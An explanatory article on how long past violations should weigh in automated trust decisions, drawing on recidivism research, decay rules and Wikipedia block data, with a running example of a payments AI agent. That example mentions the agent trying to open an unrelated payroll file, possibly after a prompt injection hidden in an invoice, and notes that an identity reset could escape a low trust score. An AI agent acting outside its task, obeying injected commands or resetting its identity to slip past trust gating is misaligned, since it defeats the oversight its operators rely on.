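# How long past misbehavior should count in automated trust decisions about people and AI agents

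## What it means for an old violation to count

In an automated trust decision, software decides, with little or no human review, whether to rely on a person or a program. It might decide whether to rent someone a flat, grant a loan, restore a suspended account, or let a program move money. Many of these decisions take into account past violations, which are recorded breaches of a law, rule or permission, whether proved in court or only alleged. The system's designer has to choose how much weight to give an old violation, and existing rules range from full weight for life to none after a set number of years.

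For example, a woman might apply for a warehouse job seven years after a court convicted her of theft. She has had no trouble with the law since, and the employer's screening software receives a report that lists the conviction. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as using tools or accounts, with limited supervision. One such agent might pay a company's suppliers and ask for permission to send a transfer, a week after the company's security software stopped it from opening a payroll file unrelated to its work. The job application and the transfer request will each get an automatic yes or no.

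### From an event to a decision

Information is lost in the steps between the theft and the hiring decision. Someone has to notice the theft and record it. A rule then turns the record into a weight, usually a number of points or a cut in a score. The system compares the total with a threshold to make the decision.

A record can leave out much of what happened. *The Paradox of Criminal History*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, describes Ms. L, who lost her US residency over a conviction for shoplifting pants. Her sentence was suspended, but immigration courts count suspended sentences when they classify an offense, so her conviction was an aggravated felony under federal law. The judge probably never learned what she had done, and it would have made no difference. The payments agent's record has even less detail. The log shows that the agent asked for a file and the software refused,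 but not whether the agent misread its instructions or followed a command that an attacker had hidden in an invoice (prompt injection). Nobody has ruled on the question, so the log contains only an allegation, unlike the applicant's file, which contains a proven offense.

The GOV.UK guide *Penalty points (endorsements)* lists 3 to 6 points for speeding in Britain, and a driver who collects 12 or more within three years can lose the right to drive. Someone with three-point offenses in January 2023, January 2024, January 2025 and December 2025 has reached 12. If the last offense had come in February 2026, the January 2023 points would have fallen outside the three years and the total would have been 9.

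### Why an AI agent has a score

An administrator can set a conventional program's permissions once because the program follows steps written in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, lists what agents do on company systems: they run code, call other programs, read databases and start other processes, often without the controls that administrators require of any other software. A key that stays valid for a whole session is a poor safeguard for agents because it also works for requests planted by an attacker.

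Engineers have begun to base what a person or agent may do on a trust score, a number computed from past conduct. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that trust in agents cannot be yes-or-no and that systems must compute it continuously. Under the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), low-trust agents work with caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation face little intervention.

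An old violation can count through simple arithmetic. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that checks every action an agent proposes before it takes effect. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each anomaly, including any request the gate refuses, cuts the score by 30 percent. Last week's refusal therefore took the payments agent from 0.8 to 0.56. The paper's sample policy for a bank lets an agent send money only at 0.8 or above, so the payments agent can't send money today. A second anomaly would lower its score to 0.39, and a third would lower it to 0.27, at which point the gate would withdraw every permission.

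Such thresholds can look more scientific than they are. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) maps a readiness score onto six levels of authority, but describes the cut-points as design values that have not been empirically calibrated.

### Keeping, showing and weighing

"Forgetting" a violation can mean deleting the record, hiding it from others, or no longer weighing it in decisions. A British drink-driving conviction has a separate time limit for each. According to GOV.UK's *How long endorsements stay on your driving record*, the entry stays on the record for 11 years from conviction. A court can take it into account if the driver commits another offense within the first 10 years. Insurers and employers may be able to find out about it only during the first 5 years, or the first 30 months if the driver is under 18.

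Deleting a record destroys it, while sealing only hides it from most users. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, describes sealed records as "legally restricted from public access". Down-weighting keeps the record visible but lowers its numerical weight. American credit-reporting law mainly limits what reports may show. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* forbids an agency to include a bankruptcy more than ten years old in a report, but does not require the agency to delete it from its files. Most other adverse items drop out of reports after seven years, but the law firm Troutman quotes the statute's exception for "records of convictions of crimes". Federal law therefore does not keep the warehouse applicant's conviction out of the report, however old it is.

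The difference between ignoring an old record and deleting it matters most when someone wants to count the record again, because a system can't count what it has deleted. Many American judges get a recommended sentence from scoring rules called sentencing guidelines, which often stop counting old convictions. The Robina Institute's *Criminal History Enhancements Sourcebook* (2015), a survey of eighteen such systems, reports that the District of Columbia dropped a felony ten years after its sentence ended, but counted every dropped felony again if another felony, or any part of its sentence, fell within the last ten years.

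Deleting the record of a violation can also leave its effect on the score in place. The score in *AGENTCAP* is a single running number, with last week's refusal already multiplied into it. If an administrator erased the log entry, the agent's score would still be 0.56.

### Terms for risk and time

In an invented example, courts convict 1,000 people on the same day, and 100 of them commit a new recorded violation within a year. The hazard is the chance of a new violation in the next period for someone who has had none since the last one, so it is 10 percent for the first year. In the second year, 45 of the other 900 commit one, so the hazard is 5 percent. It falls to 4, 3 and 2 percent in the following three years.

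These figures mean little without a base rate, which is how often violations occur in a comparison group. If 20 in every 1,000 people with no record commit a violation in a given year, the base rate is 2 percent. Someone who has stayed out of trouble for four years faces a hazard of 2 percent in the fifth and has drawn level. Four years is then the redemption time: the clean period after which a person's risk matches that of a chosen comparison group. The choice of group does a lot of work here. Measured against warehouse applicants in general, with a base rate of, say, 4 percent, the redemption time would be two years. (The studies of real offenders that the Robina Institute cites, which compare them with people who have no record, suggest something like seven to ten.)

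The clean period is the time since the last recorded violation, seven years for the applicant and seven days for the agent. Its meaning depends on exposure, the opportunities to commit a violation that someone would have detected. If the applicant had spent four of her seven years in prison, she would have had only three years to steal from a shop. An agent may take thousands of actions in a week, or none if its owner has switched it off, and its clean period is seven days either way.

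A forecast also depends on the date it starts from. *Providing Another Chance* (2022) proposes a "reset principle" of assessing risk as of the background check rather than the conviction. In the invented figures, a newly convicted person has a 10 percent chance of a new violation within a year. After four clean years that chance is 2 percent, so an employer who still uses the 10 percent figure overstates the risk fivefold.

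### Cut-off, decay and permanent record

A look-back period is the stretch of time before a decision within which a violation may count. At its far edge the weight drops from full to nothing. Decay is a rule that lowers the weight of a violation, or moves a score, as time or events pass, and its usual measure is the half-life, the time after which the weight has fallen to half. With a half-life *h*, a violation of starting weight *W* weighs *W* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after time *t*. A permanent record keeps its full weight for good. Give the theft conviction 100 points, and compare a seven-year look-back period, a half-life of three and a half years, and a permanent record:

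| Time since the conviction | Seven-year look-back | Half-life of 3.5 years | Permanent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.5 years | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| One day short of 7 years | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| One day past 7 years | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 14 years | 0 | 6 | 100 |

Under the look-back rule, two days decide whether the applicant is refused. Decay also produces a sudden cutoff if the employer sets a threshold. If the employer refuses anyone above 30 points, the conviction falls below that threshold after about six years and one month, and for a person with a single violation the rule behaves exactly like a look-back period of that length. The two rules can give different results when the person has another violation. After nine years, the conviction still weighs 17 points under decay. A new minor violation worth 20 would bring the total to 37 and lead to a refusal, while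 the look-back rule would count only the 20.

Sentencing lawyers use "decay" differently, to mean that a conviction stops counting entirely after a set number of years, whatever the person has done since. They call it a "gap" rule if the person must also have stayed free of crime. Both rules need a date from which to count the years, and a careless choice has odd results. In the Robina Institute's example, Minnesota counted a felony until fifteen years after the end of the sentence, including probation. A felony with the state's average prison term therefore counted for about 19 years, and one with its average probation term for a drug offense counted for about 22.

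Many designs gradually move every score towards a baseline, the score given to someone or something with no record. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the baseline is 0.5 and the half-life is 30 days, so an agent that has fallen to 0.2 climbs to 0.35 after a month of inactivity and 0.425 after two. An agent that has earned 0.9 drops to 0.7 in the same month, because good conduct fades as fast as bad. Other designs let scores decay towards zero, so inactivity lowers trust instead of restoring it. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), an abandoned add-on falls from 0.85 to 0.35 in 90 days.

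In *AGENTCAP*, time alone does not change an agent's score. Each normal action closes one percent of the gap between the score and 1, so the payments agent needs 79 normal actions to climb from 0.56 back past 0.8, which could take an hour or a month. An identity reset means leaving a bad record behind by returning under a new name, account or key. If the system allowed this, it might be quicker for the agent's owner, because a newcomer starts at 0.8.

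### Why the past counts at all

How long a violation should count depends on why it counts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025), part of the guidelines for federal judges, gives three reasons for considering a defendant's criminal record: desert, because a repeat offender is more culpable than a first offender; deterrence, because punishing repeat offenses more harshly sends a message to society; and prediction, because a record bears on the likelihood of further crime.

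If an old violation counts only because it predicts new ones, it should weigh heavily while it still predicts a higher risk than the comparison group's, less as the gap narrows, and nothing after the redemption time. On this view, how long a violation should count is a factual question, and the answer will differ between thieves and drunk drivers, or between one AI agent and the next. But if risk is all that matters, every other predictor should count too, which most people don't want. The U.S. Sentencing Commission concedes that age and drug abuse correlate highly with reoffending but leaves both out of the score "for policy reasons".

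If the purpose is deterrence, the length of time a violation counts is part of the penalty, and people must know it in advance for it to work. That time should be long enough to outweigh what a violator stands to gain, regardless of the risk the violator poses now. Permanent memory may not be the best deterrent, because it removes a reason to behave well afterwards. A gap rule restores that reason by rewarding a clean period. With AI agents, it is unclear whom the penalty would deter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* expects agents to behave reliably because a damaged reputation would reduce their future earnings, but the company that runs the agent may well be the one that bears the loss.

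On a desert view, an old violation counts because it affects how much blame a person deserves for a new one. The best-known defense of this view is von Hirsch's (1981) *Desert and Previous Convictions in Sentencing*. He argues that first-time offenders can plead that the act was out of character. The plea does not excuse the act, but it softens the judgment of the person, and it loses force with each repetition. First-time offenders are therefore punished less, and repeat offenders lose that reduction. Roberts (2008), in *Punishing Persistence*, also justifies counting prior convictions on grounds of culpability. Critics reply that the offender has already been punished for the earlier crime. Von Hirsch answers that repeat offenders get only the full blame for the new act, with nothing added for the old one.

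Judging people by what they deserve gives no fixed date after which past violations stop counting. But their spacing can matter. The commission that wrote Minnesota's sentencing guidelines thought three felony sentences within five years were a sign of greater culpability than three within twenty. The effect of past violations is also limited, because once they have used up the leniency a person would otherwise get, further violations can't take away more.

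This argument applies only when there is a new wrong to judge. A court could use it to decide how severely to sentence the warehouse applicant if she steals again. When she only applies for a job, there is no new act to blame her for. An employer who rejects her over the old theft must either argue that it predicts how she will behave or treat the rejection as a further part of her original punishment. If the rejection is punishment, it should have an end date, like the rest of the sentence.

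## How the risk of reoffending falls with time

An employer who rejects the warehouse applicant because they expect her to steal again is making a factual claim about how likely people are to reoffend seven years after a conviction. For a long time, hardly anyone checked such claims. Criminologists knew that most reoffending comes early. In two studies of released American prisoners, about two thirds of those rearrested within three years were rearrested in the first. Researchers therefore tended to stop tracking people after about five years, and users of background checks set their own limits. The agency that vets workers at US ports picked seven years for certain crimes. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) wrote that they knew of no evidence for that number and guessed that it was chosen because five years seemed too short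 and ten too long.

One study followed 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, in 1976 and 1977 for more than twenty years. Thirty percent were never arrested again, and half of the others were arrested within 2.2 years. Of those who stayed free of crime for the first ten years, 3.3 percent had a new conviction in the next ten. RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) ranks the time since the last conviction as the most reliable single predictor of future behavior, ahead of age and the number of convictions.

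### First arrests in New York, 1980

Blumstein and Nakamura obtained New York State's records on the more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest came in 1980, covering the next 27 years. They concentrated on people arrested at 16, 18 or 20 (New York treated 16-year-olds as adults) for robbery, burglary or aggravated assault. These crimes are common and serious, but a first arrest for one of them seldom leads to a long prison term, which would reduce the time in which the person could reoffend. About 10 percent of the people arrested for robbery did go to prison, and leaving them out made no important difference to the results.

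For each year after the first arrest, Blumstein and Nakamura calculated the hazard by dividing the number of people arrested again that year by the number who had reached that year without a new arrest. They counted new arrests for any offense except drunk driving, but left out arrests within 30 days of the first, which might have concerned the same crime.

### Catching up with people of the same age

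Blumstein and Nakamura tried two comparison groups to find the redemption time. The more lenient was everyone of the same age in New York. For someone first arrested at 18 in 1980, they divided the arrests of 18-year-olds that year by the number of 18-year-olds in the state, then did the same for 19-year-olds in 1981, and so on. The comparison group therefore aged alongside the sample and lived through the same crime waves.

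The two curves cross because the general population includes people who are committing crimes now, while the sample after five years contains only people with five clean years. The crossing came after these clean periods, in years:

| First arrest for | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

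People who start younger take longer to catch up, and those who commit robbery take longest at every age. The decimals suggest more precision than the data support, since the figure for assault at 20 comes from 169 people.

At the crossing, the yearly risk of arrest across the groups ranged from 8.6 percent for those first arrested at 20 to 10.5 percent for some of those first arrested at 16. People whose risk had fallen to the general level were still quite likely to be arrested, because arrest was common among young New Yorkers in the 1980s.

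The comparison also favors people with records because the two curves count arrests differently. The general-population curve divides total arrests by the number of people, so a man arrested four times in a year adds four arrests to it, while the hazard counts only each person's next arrest. If the general-population curve counted people arrested instead, it would be lower, and the two curves would cross later.

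Blumstein and Nakamura give other reasons to think their times are too short. New York's files contain no arrests in other states, and one study found that 7.6 percent of released prisoners had a new arrest outside the state that released them. Many of the 1980 arrests never led to a conviction, and people who were in fact guilty would probably take longer to reach the same low risk. However, the sample leaves out people whose only arrests New York had sealed. They may have been at lower risk than the rest, so leaving them out may have made the times too long.

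### Catching up with people who have no arrests

An employer choosing between two applicants of the same age, one with a record and one without, needs a stricter comparison, with people who have never been arrested. The state keeps no files on those people, so Blumstein and Nakamura estimated their risk of arrest. For each age, they took the state's population, subtracted everyone who would already have been arrested, and divided the number of first arrests at that age by the remainder. The estimated risk was under 3 percent a year even at 16 and lower at older ages.

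Against this group the curves never cross. The hazard for people with an arrest falls quickly and comes very close, but it stays slightly higher even after twenty years. The redemption time then depends on how large a gap the employer will tolerate. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard after *t* clean years, *n*(*t*) the risk of people of the same age with no arrests, and δ the tolerated gap, the redemption time is the first *t* at which

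upper confidence limit of *h*(*t*) ≤ *n*(*t*) + δ.

Few people remain in the count after many clean years, so the estimates become uncertain, and using the upper limit lengthens the redemption time to allow for this. Many researchers instead treat two risks as equal once the difference between them is no longer statistically significant. That test gives a shorter redemption time when the sample is smaller, because a wide margin of error can hide a real difference.

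With δ, the allowed gap in risk, set at 0.05, someone first arrested at 18 for a property crime needs 4.8 clean years, and someone first arrested for a violent crime needs 8.0. Without the safety margin, the figures are 4.2 and 7.0. The risk for people with no arrests is under 3 percent, so at 4.2 years the risk for someone first arrested for a property crime is still more than two and a half times as high. A smaller δ means a longer wait, and Blumstein and Nakamura mention that some choices would extend it to as much as 25 years.

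### Philadelphia, Racine and the Netherlands

The New York study built on earlier work that followed everyone born in one place in one year, which provides a comparison group of people with no record. *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, 2006) examined whether an old arrest ever stops predicting a new one, using the records of 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958. A man with a single arrest at 18 and none since had a 2 percent chance of arrest in a four-month period at age 25, and a 7.2 percent chance over two years. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of this research, *Megan Kurlychek*, reports that after six to seven years the risks for people with an old arrest and people with no record are similar but not equal.

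Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway (2007), in *Enduring Risk?*, repeated the analysis with police contacts of people born in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1942. After about seven years, they found little or no distinguishable difference in risk between people with an old record and people with none. This isn't necessarily stronger evidence than the Philadelphia result, because a small sample makes a difference harder to detect. Both studies found that the remaining gap is small after about seven years, but they leave open whether it ever closes.

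All these people had short records, but *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) examined people convicted in the Netherlands whose age and number of earlier convictions varied widely. Young people with little history had about the same risk of offending as people without convictions after roughly ten years without a new conviction, and older people reached that point considerably sooner. People with long criminal histories took more than twenty years or never reached it. A rule that takes its time limit from studies of first arrests will therefore be too generous to someone with fifteen convictions. Applying a single limit to everyone will also be too harsh on someone with one conviction at 45.

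*Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an analysis of convictions in North Carolina covering more than a million people, a much larger dataset than the Dutch one. After enough time without a new conviction, even people who began in the highest-risk group had risks similar to those who began in the lowest. This is compatible with the Dutch finding, because the lowest-risk group in North Carolina also had convictions, whereas the Dutch comparison group had none. The risk for people with long records can fall to that of people with short ones and still be higher than the risk for people with no record.

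The same data show that most people with a conviction never get another. Figures from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics give the opposite impression because they show that most released prisoners are convicted again. Part of the reason may be that people who go to prison repeatedly are more likely to appear in a sample of released prisoners. Suppose that over ten years 90 people in a town go to prison once, and 10 others go every year. In a typical year the prison releases about 9 of the first group and all 10 of the second, so more than half of those released will return, although 90 percent of the people who ever went to prison went only once. *Providing Another Chance* recommends that policymakers take note of this difference before they set rules for everyone with a record.

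### Other years, other states

New York in 1980 could have been a special case, so Blumstein and Nakamura (2012) repeated the analysis in *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times* with first arrests from 1985 and 1990 and with 1980 arrests from Florida and Illinois. This time they looked mainly at people who were arrested between the ages of 19 and 30 and convicted.

Crime had changed a great deal in those years. Arrest rates for violence were between 1.4 and 2 times as high in 1990 as in the 1980s samples, and drug arrests had multiplied. The hazards for the later groups began about 20 percent higher than for the 1980 group, but after about six and a half years all three were close. Florida's began about a quarter higher than New York's and Illinois's dropped below it for several years, and they too drew together after about ten years. People who get through the first several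 years without an arrest look much alike wherever and whenever they started, either because those most prone to crime have already left the count or because staying clean changes people. (The gap between Black and white people's risk of rearrest also narrowed with time.)

Blumstein and Nakamura made these comparisons against two fixed levels of risk, because a crime wave raises the general population's arrest rate and makes it easier for people with a past arrest to match. The first level was a 10 percent yearly risk of arrest, roughly the risk at the 2009 crossing. The second was 3 percent, roughly two percentage points above the risk for people with no arrests. For people first arrested at 19 or 20, the risk took 3 to 4 years to fall below 10 percent after a property crime, about 4 years after a drug crime and 4 to 7 years after a violent crime. It took 8 to 11 years to fall below 3 percent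 after a property crime and 11 to 15 years after a violent crime.

The estimates for drug crimes vary more than the report's summary suggests. The summary gives 10 to 14 years for the 3 percent level, but the separate estimates range from 7.6 years in Florida to 14.1 in Illinois. For the other crimes, estimates from different places and years usually differed by about two years.

Later studies cover many more people. In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) used records from seven states between 1992 and 2021 to fit a model for judging job candidates. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, which presents a risk tool for people serving those sentences, reports that a model's errors accumulate over the years if it leaves out the time someone has spent without offending.

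### Which crime comes next

The risk of any arrest is a crude measure for an employer worried about a specific offense, such as violence in a care home or theft in a shop, because it also includes arrests for disorderly conduct. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore also calculated the risk of particular kinds of new arrest. For someone first arrested for violence at 19 or 20, the chance of a new arrest after ten clean years was about 5 percent a year for any offense and close to 1 percent for violence.

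Bushway told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in *Statement of Shawn D. Bushway*, that the type of the old crime is largely irrelevant because offenders are generalists. The New York data support this only in part. Among people first arrested for a property crime at 19 or 20, 52 percent of those with a new arrest within five years were arrested for a property crime again, compared with 33 percent of those whose new arrest came between five and ten years later. An old violent record signaled a higher risk of violence for about ten years, while an old property record signaled a higher risk of property crime than other records for about five.

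The waits are longer if an employer accepts only a 1 percent yearly chance of an arrest for the crime it fears. For people first arrested at 19 or 20, the risk of an arrest for violence took 14.7 years to fall that low if the first arrest was for a violent crime, 13.3 if it was for a public-order offense, such as carrying an illegal weapon, and 7.3 if it was for a property crime. People first arrested for a property crime between 25 and 30 took 12.5 years to fall below a 1 percent risk of another such arrest, against 9.2 for those first arrested at 19 or 20. This reverses the usual finding that people first arrested later reach a low risk sooner. The wait differs for sexual offenses, and a review, *Sex Offender Recidivism*, cites an estimate of 17 years for adolescents.

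### How the comparison group changes the answer

The table below gives the clean periods from Blumstein and Nakamura's two studies under different standards. The people in the first two rows and the last were 18 at their first arrest, while those in the middle rows were 19 or 20 and had been convicted. These differences affect the results much less than the choice of standard does.

| Standard a person with a record must meet | Old property crime | Old violent crime |
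|---|---|---|
| Same risk as everyone of the same age | 3.8 years (burglary) | 4.3 years (assault) or 7.7 (robbery) |
| Within 5 points of people with no arrests | 4.8 years | 8.0 years |
| Yearly risk of any arrest below 10 percent | 3 to 4 years | 4 to 7 years |
| Yearly risk of any arrest below 3 percent | 8 to 11 years | 11 to 15 years |
| Yearly risk of an arrest for the same kind of crime below 1 percent | 9.2 years | 14.7 years |
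| Same risk as people with no arrests | not reached in 20 years | not reached in 20 years |

If the warehouse applicant was 19 at her conviction and had no earlier record, her seven clean years are about twice what the 10 percent standard requires, but too few for the 3 percent standard or the 1 percent standard for theft.

People who cite this research often don't state which standard the figures use. Community Legal Services of Philadelphia's *Redemption and Recidivism* (2023), a paper arguing for clearing old records, gives the "point of redemption" as 4 years for drug crimes, 3 to 4 for property crimes and 4 to 7 for violent ones. It uses the 10 percent level and omits the longer figures for 3 percent. (The group's own proposal is more cautious, with five years for misdemeanors and ten for non-violent felonies.) Denver (2017), in *Evaluating the Impact of “Old” Criminal Conviction Decision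 Guidelines*, summarizes the same research as 7 to 10 years on average, which is also defensible but answers a different question.

The most serious criticism of the standard method is that it compares people only with others of their own age. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues, 2017) describes two people, convicted at 20 and at 30, who have each gone ten years without an arrest. The younger one's risk of arrest has to match that of the average 30-year-old with no record, while the older one's has to match that of the average 40-year-old with no record, which is lower. The older person faces a stricter test, and it is hard to see why an employer would want that.

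The method also doesn't account for whom the employer already hires. A firm might hire 25-year-olds without records but refuse a 30-year-old whose conviction is nine years old. Among people without records, 25-year-olds are at higher risk than 30-year-olds, so the firm may be refusing someone safer than the people it hires. To see how often this happens, DeWitt and colleagues studied 139,697 people who had taken entry-level jobs in long-term care, subject to a background check. Many of the workers without records failed the standard that redemption research sets for people with records.

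DeWitt and colleagues propose a single risk threshold for everyone, set so that a clear majority of people without records would pass. They estimate that it would also clear a sizable minority of people with records, without exposing employers to more risk than they already accept from staff who have none. The sample covers one industry in one state, and they say that other kinds of work need testing. Whatever the results elsewhere, an employer who accepts a given risk from a young applicant with no record has no risk-based reason to reject an older applicant with an old conviction who poses the same risk.

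A fixed risk level also makes the clean period less important, because age and other factors can lower a person's risk too. Someone may therefore pass with fewer clean years than a time limit would require.

### The data industry's objections

Sedgwick, a former director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, criticized the Philadelphia and New York studies in *Overview of Selected Current Research*. Sedgwick wrote the paper for the Consumer Data Industry Association, the trade body for companies that compile credit and background reports. Those companies have an interest in old records keeping their value. Some of the objections have held up better than others.

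His objection that one city and one state could not represent the whole country was fair when he made it. The 2012 extension largely resolved it, at least for New York, Florida and Illinois and for people first arrested between 1980 and 1990. The related objection that the studies missed arrests elsewhere still holds, because the extension also relied on each state's own records.

Sedgwick also stresses that people with a past arrest always remain at higher risk, and that the difference is always statistically significant. The risk did stay higher in both studies, and Blumstein himself had testified in court that even twenty crime-free years do not show that a person with a violent conviction is no riskier than someone with no violent history. But the New York paper does not report that the difference was always significant, and even a significant difference can be small. From the New York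 graph, Sedgwick reads a wait of at least 23 years before the two risks roughly coincide, whereas the later data show the yearly risk below 3 percent after 8 to 15 years. His Philadelphia figures are inconsistent. He reports that a man with one arrest at 18 is twice as likely as a man with none to be arrested within four months at 25, and five and a half times as likely within two years. He puts the risks for men with one arrest at 2 and 7.2 percent, so the risks for men without a record would be 1 percent over four months and only 1.3 percent over two years. That would leave almost no arrests among them in the last twenty months, so at least one of the two ratios must be wrong.

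He argues that, at the crossing, the 10 percent risk of an arrest within the year would worry many employers. It might, but a randomly chosen New Yorker of that age has the same risk, so an employer who rejected applicants because of it would have to stop hiring young people. After ten years without an arrest, the risk for people first arrested for violence is about half that, and most of their new arrests are for something other than violence.

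His best objection is to the tolerated gap of five points, which he calls "a bit of a carnival shell game". He asks what multiple of the ordinary risk it represents and why an employer should accept it. In the New York figures, the multiple is more than two and a half. Nothing in the data makes five points the right gap, and using the 2012 study's stricter gap of about two points adds roughly three to seven years to the wait. Research on arrests can't settle how much extra risk to accept, because that depends on the job, how closely the worker is supervised and what harm a bad hire could do.

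Sedgwick concludes that employers need more information, including the arrest risk for each applicant's age group. He points out that a 41-year-old whose only offense was at 18 may well be a safer hire than an 18-year-old with no offenses. Blumstein and Nakamura had already made this point in a footnote, and DeWitt and colleagues make a similar argument for hiring more people with records.

### Blocked Wikipedia editors

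Wikipedia's block records can help show whether risk also falls with time for misbehavior other than crime. The site's volunteer administrators can block an editor temporarily, usually for about a day, and they log every block publicly. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, used the log to follow 6,026 editors after their first block for personal attacks, harassment, edit warring or disruptive editing. They left out accounts with less than a month of activity or fewer than eight comments, to exclude people who had joined only to cause trouble.

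Of these editors, 52.3 percent received another block at some point, 15.4 percent within the first week and 38.5 percent within six months. (The paper's introduction gives 18 percent for six months, apparently for a narrower group of established members.) Based on the 15.4 and 38.5 percent figures, the chance of a new block after the first week works out at a little over 1 percent a week on average for the rest of the six months. As with arrests, the risk is high at first, then stays low for a long time.

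The risk falls much faster among editors, however. The median wait was 32 days among editors with a second block and 2.2 years, about 25 times as long, among the New Jersey felons with a new arrest. Editors have far more chances in a week to break a rule, and to have someone notice, than most people have to commit a crime. A fixed limit, such as seven years, therefore can't be carried over from criminal records to an online service, and each setting needs its own measurement.

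Some of the apparent fall comes from editors leaving, since someone who has left can't be blocked again. Thirty percent of the editors stopped commenting within six months, and 10 percent stopped during the block itself. To account for this in one part of the study, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil paired each editor who was blocked again with one who wasn't but who had made at least as many comments and edits to comments. Editors who were blocked again had been more active each day before their first block and had interacted with a narrower circle of people. Even so, a model given editors' activity and time on the site correctly picked which member of a pair would be blocked again within six months only 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

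The study's graph plots the chance of a block against the time since an editor joined the site. Editors with an earlier block were more likely to be blocked than those without, though their risk fell steeply over their first year on the site, while the chance of a first block stayed flat. A moderator deciding whether to trust an editor would need to know how the risk changes with time since the last block, but nobody has plotted that, so the study can't give a redemption time.

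Longer blocks were not associated with fewer repeat offenses, but they were associated with more editors leaving. Editors who apologized were blocked again less often, as were those whose block an administrator shortened. This may be because they felt fairly treated, or because administrators can tell who is unlikely to offend again. The log tracks accounts, not people, so a blocked editor who came back under a new name would count as having left without reoffending.

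## What a clean period proves

The risk of an arrest, or of a Wikipedia block, could fall with time for two reasons. People may change as they grow older, find work, or decide that the trouble isn't worth it. The average risk can also fall even if no individual has changed, because researchers measure it only among people who are still clean. The people most likely to offend leave that group early, and those who remain may have been low-risk from the start.

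### A falling curve without any change

Sorting alone can lower a group's average hazard. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people convicted on the same day, 300 are high-risk, with a yearly hazard of 0.30, and 700 are low-risk, with a hazard of 0.02. These hazards never change, and nobody can tell from outside which people are high-risk. In the first year, 90 high-risk and 14 low-risk people commit a new violation, so the average hazard is 10.4 percent. Of the 896 people who remain clean, 210 are high-risk. In the second year, 63 high-risk and about 14 low-risk people commit a new violation, and the average hazard falls to 8.6 percent.

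| Clean years | High-risk people left | Low-risk people left | High-risk share | Average hazard for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 30% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 210 | 686 | 23% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 147 | 672 | 18% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 50 | 633 | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 572 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

After ten years the average hazard has fallen by more than three quarters, even though each person is exactly as likely to offend as on the day of conviction. Like the real curves, this one is steep at first and then nearly flat. It levels off at 2 percent because by then nearly everyone remaining is low-risk.

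Sorting also makes different groups' hazards converge. If half the people in another group are high-risk, its hazard falls from 16 percent to 2.9 percent after ten clean years, only half a percentage point above the first group's. Sorting alone could therefore explain the convergence that Bushway and colleagues found in North Carolina.

Change within individuals could also produce this pattern. If all 1,000 people started with a hazard of 10.4 percent and each person's hazard fell at the right pace, the yearly counts would be identical, so a hazard curve can't show which process produced it.

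### One applicant's clean years

An employer has one applicant, not a thousand, and wants to know how likely she is to be high-risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer in four steps:

1. Start with the odds before any clean time. With 30 high-risk people for every 70 low-risk ones, the odds are 30/70, or 0.429.
2. Work out how likely one clean year is for each type. It is 0.70 for a high-risk person and 0.98 for a low-risk one, so the ratio is 0.714.
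3. Multiply the odds by that ratio for each clean year. One year brings them to 0.306, which is a 23 percent chance of being high-risk. Ten years bring them to 0.0148, a chance of 1.5 percent.
4. Average the two hazards using that chance. After ten years, 0.015 × 0.30 + 0.985 × 0.02 gives 2.4 percent.

If the warehouse applicant came from this group, then after seven clean years she would have a 3.9 percent chance of being high-risk and a 3.1 percent chance of a violation in the coming year. If she had spent four of those years in prison, only three would count, and the chances would rise to 13.5 and 5.8 percent.

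The same arithmetic applies to a new violation. A high-risk person is 15 times as likely as a low-risk person to commit one in a given year, so a violation multiplies the odds that the person is high-risk by 15. After ten clean years, it would raise the chance of being high-risk from 1.5 percent to 18 percent, the same as after two clean years. One violation therefore cancels about eight clean years in this group. A rule that restarts the clock after a violation goes too far, because it treats the person as if the chance were 30 percent again.

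### Evidence that people also change

For crime, sorting can't be the whole explanation. RAND reproduces a well-known graph of arrests per 100,000 people at each age, which peak in youth and then fall quickly. The graph counts the whole population, including people with earlier arrests, so people who offend stay in the count. Prison takes some of the most active offenders off the streets, but most of the fall has to come from people committing fewer crimes as they age.

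Released prisoners show a similar pattern. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) reports that, among people released in 34 states in 2012, 81 percent of those who were 24 or younger at release were arrested again within five years, compared with 26 percent of those who were 65 or older. None of them had just spent a long clean period in the community, so sorting by clean time can't explain the gap, although people who enter prison late in life may differ from those who enter young.

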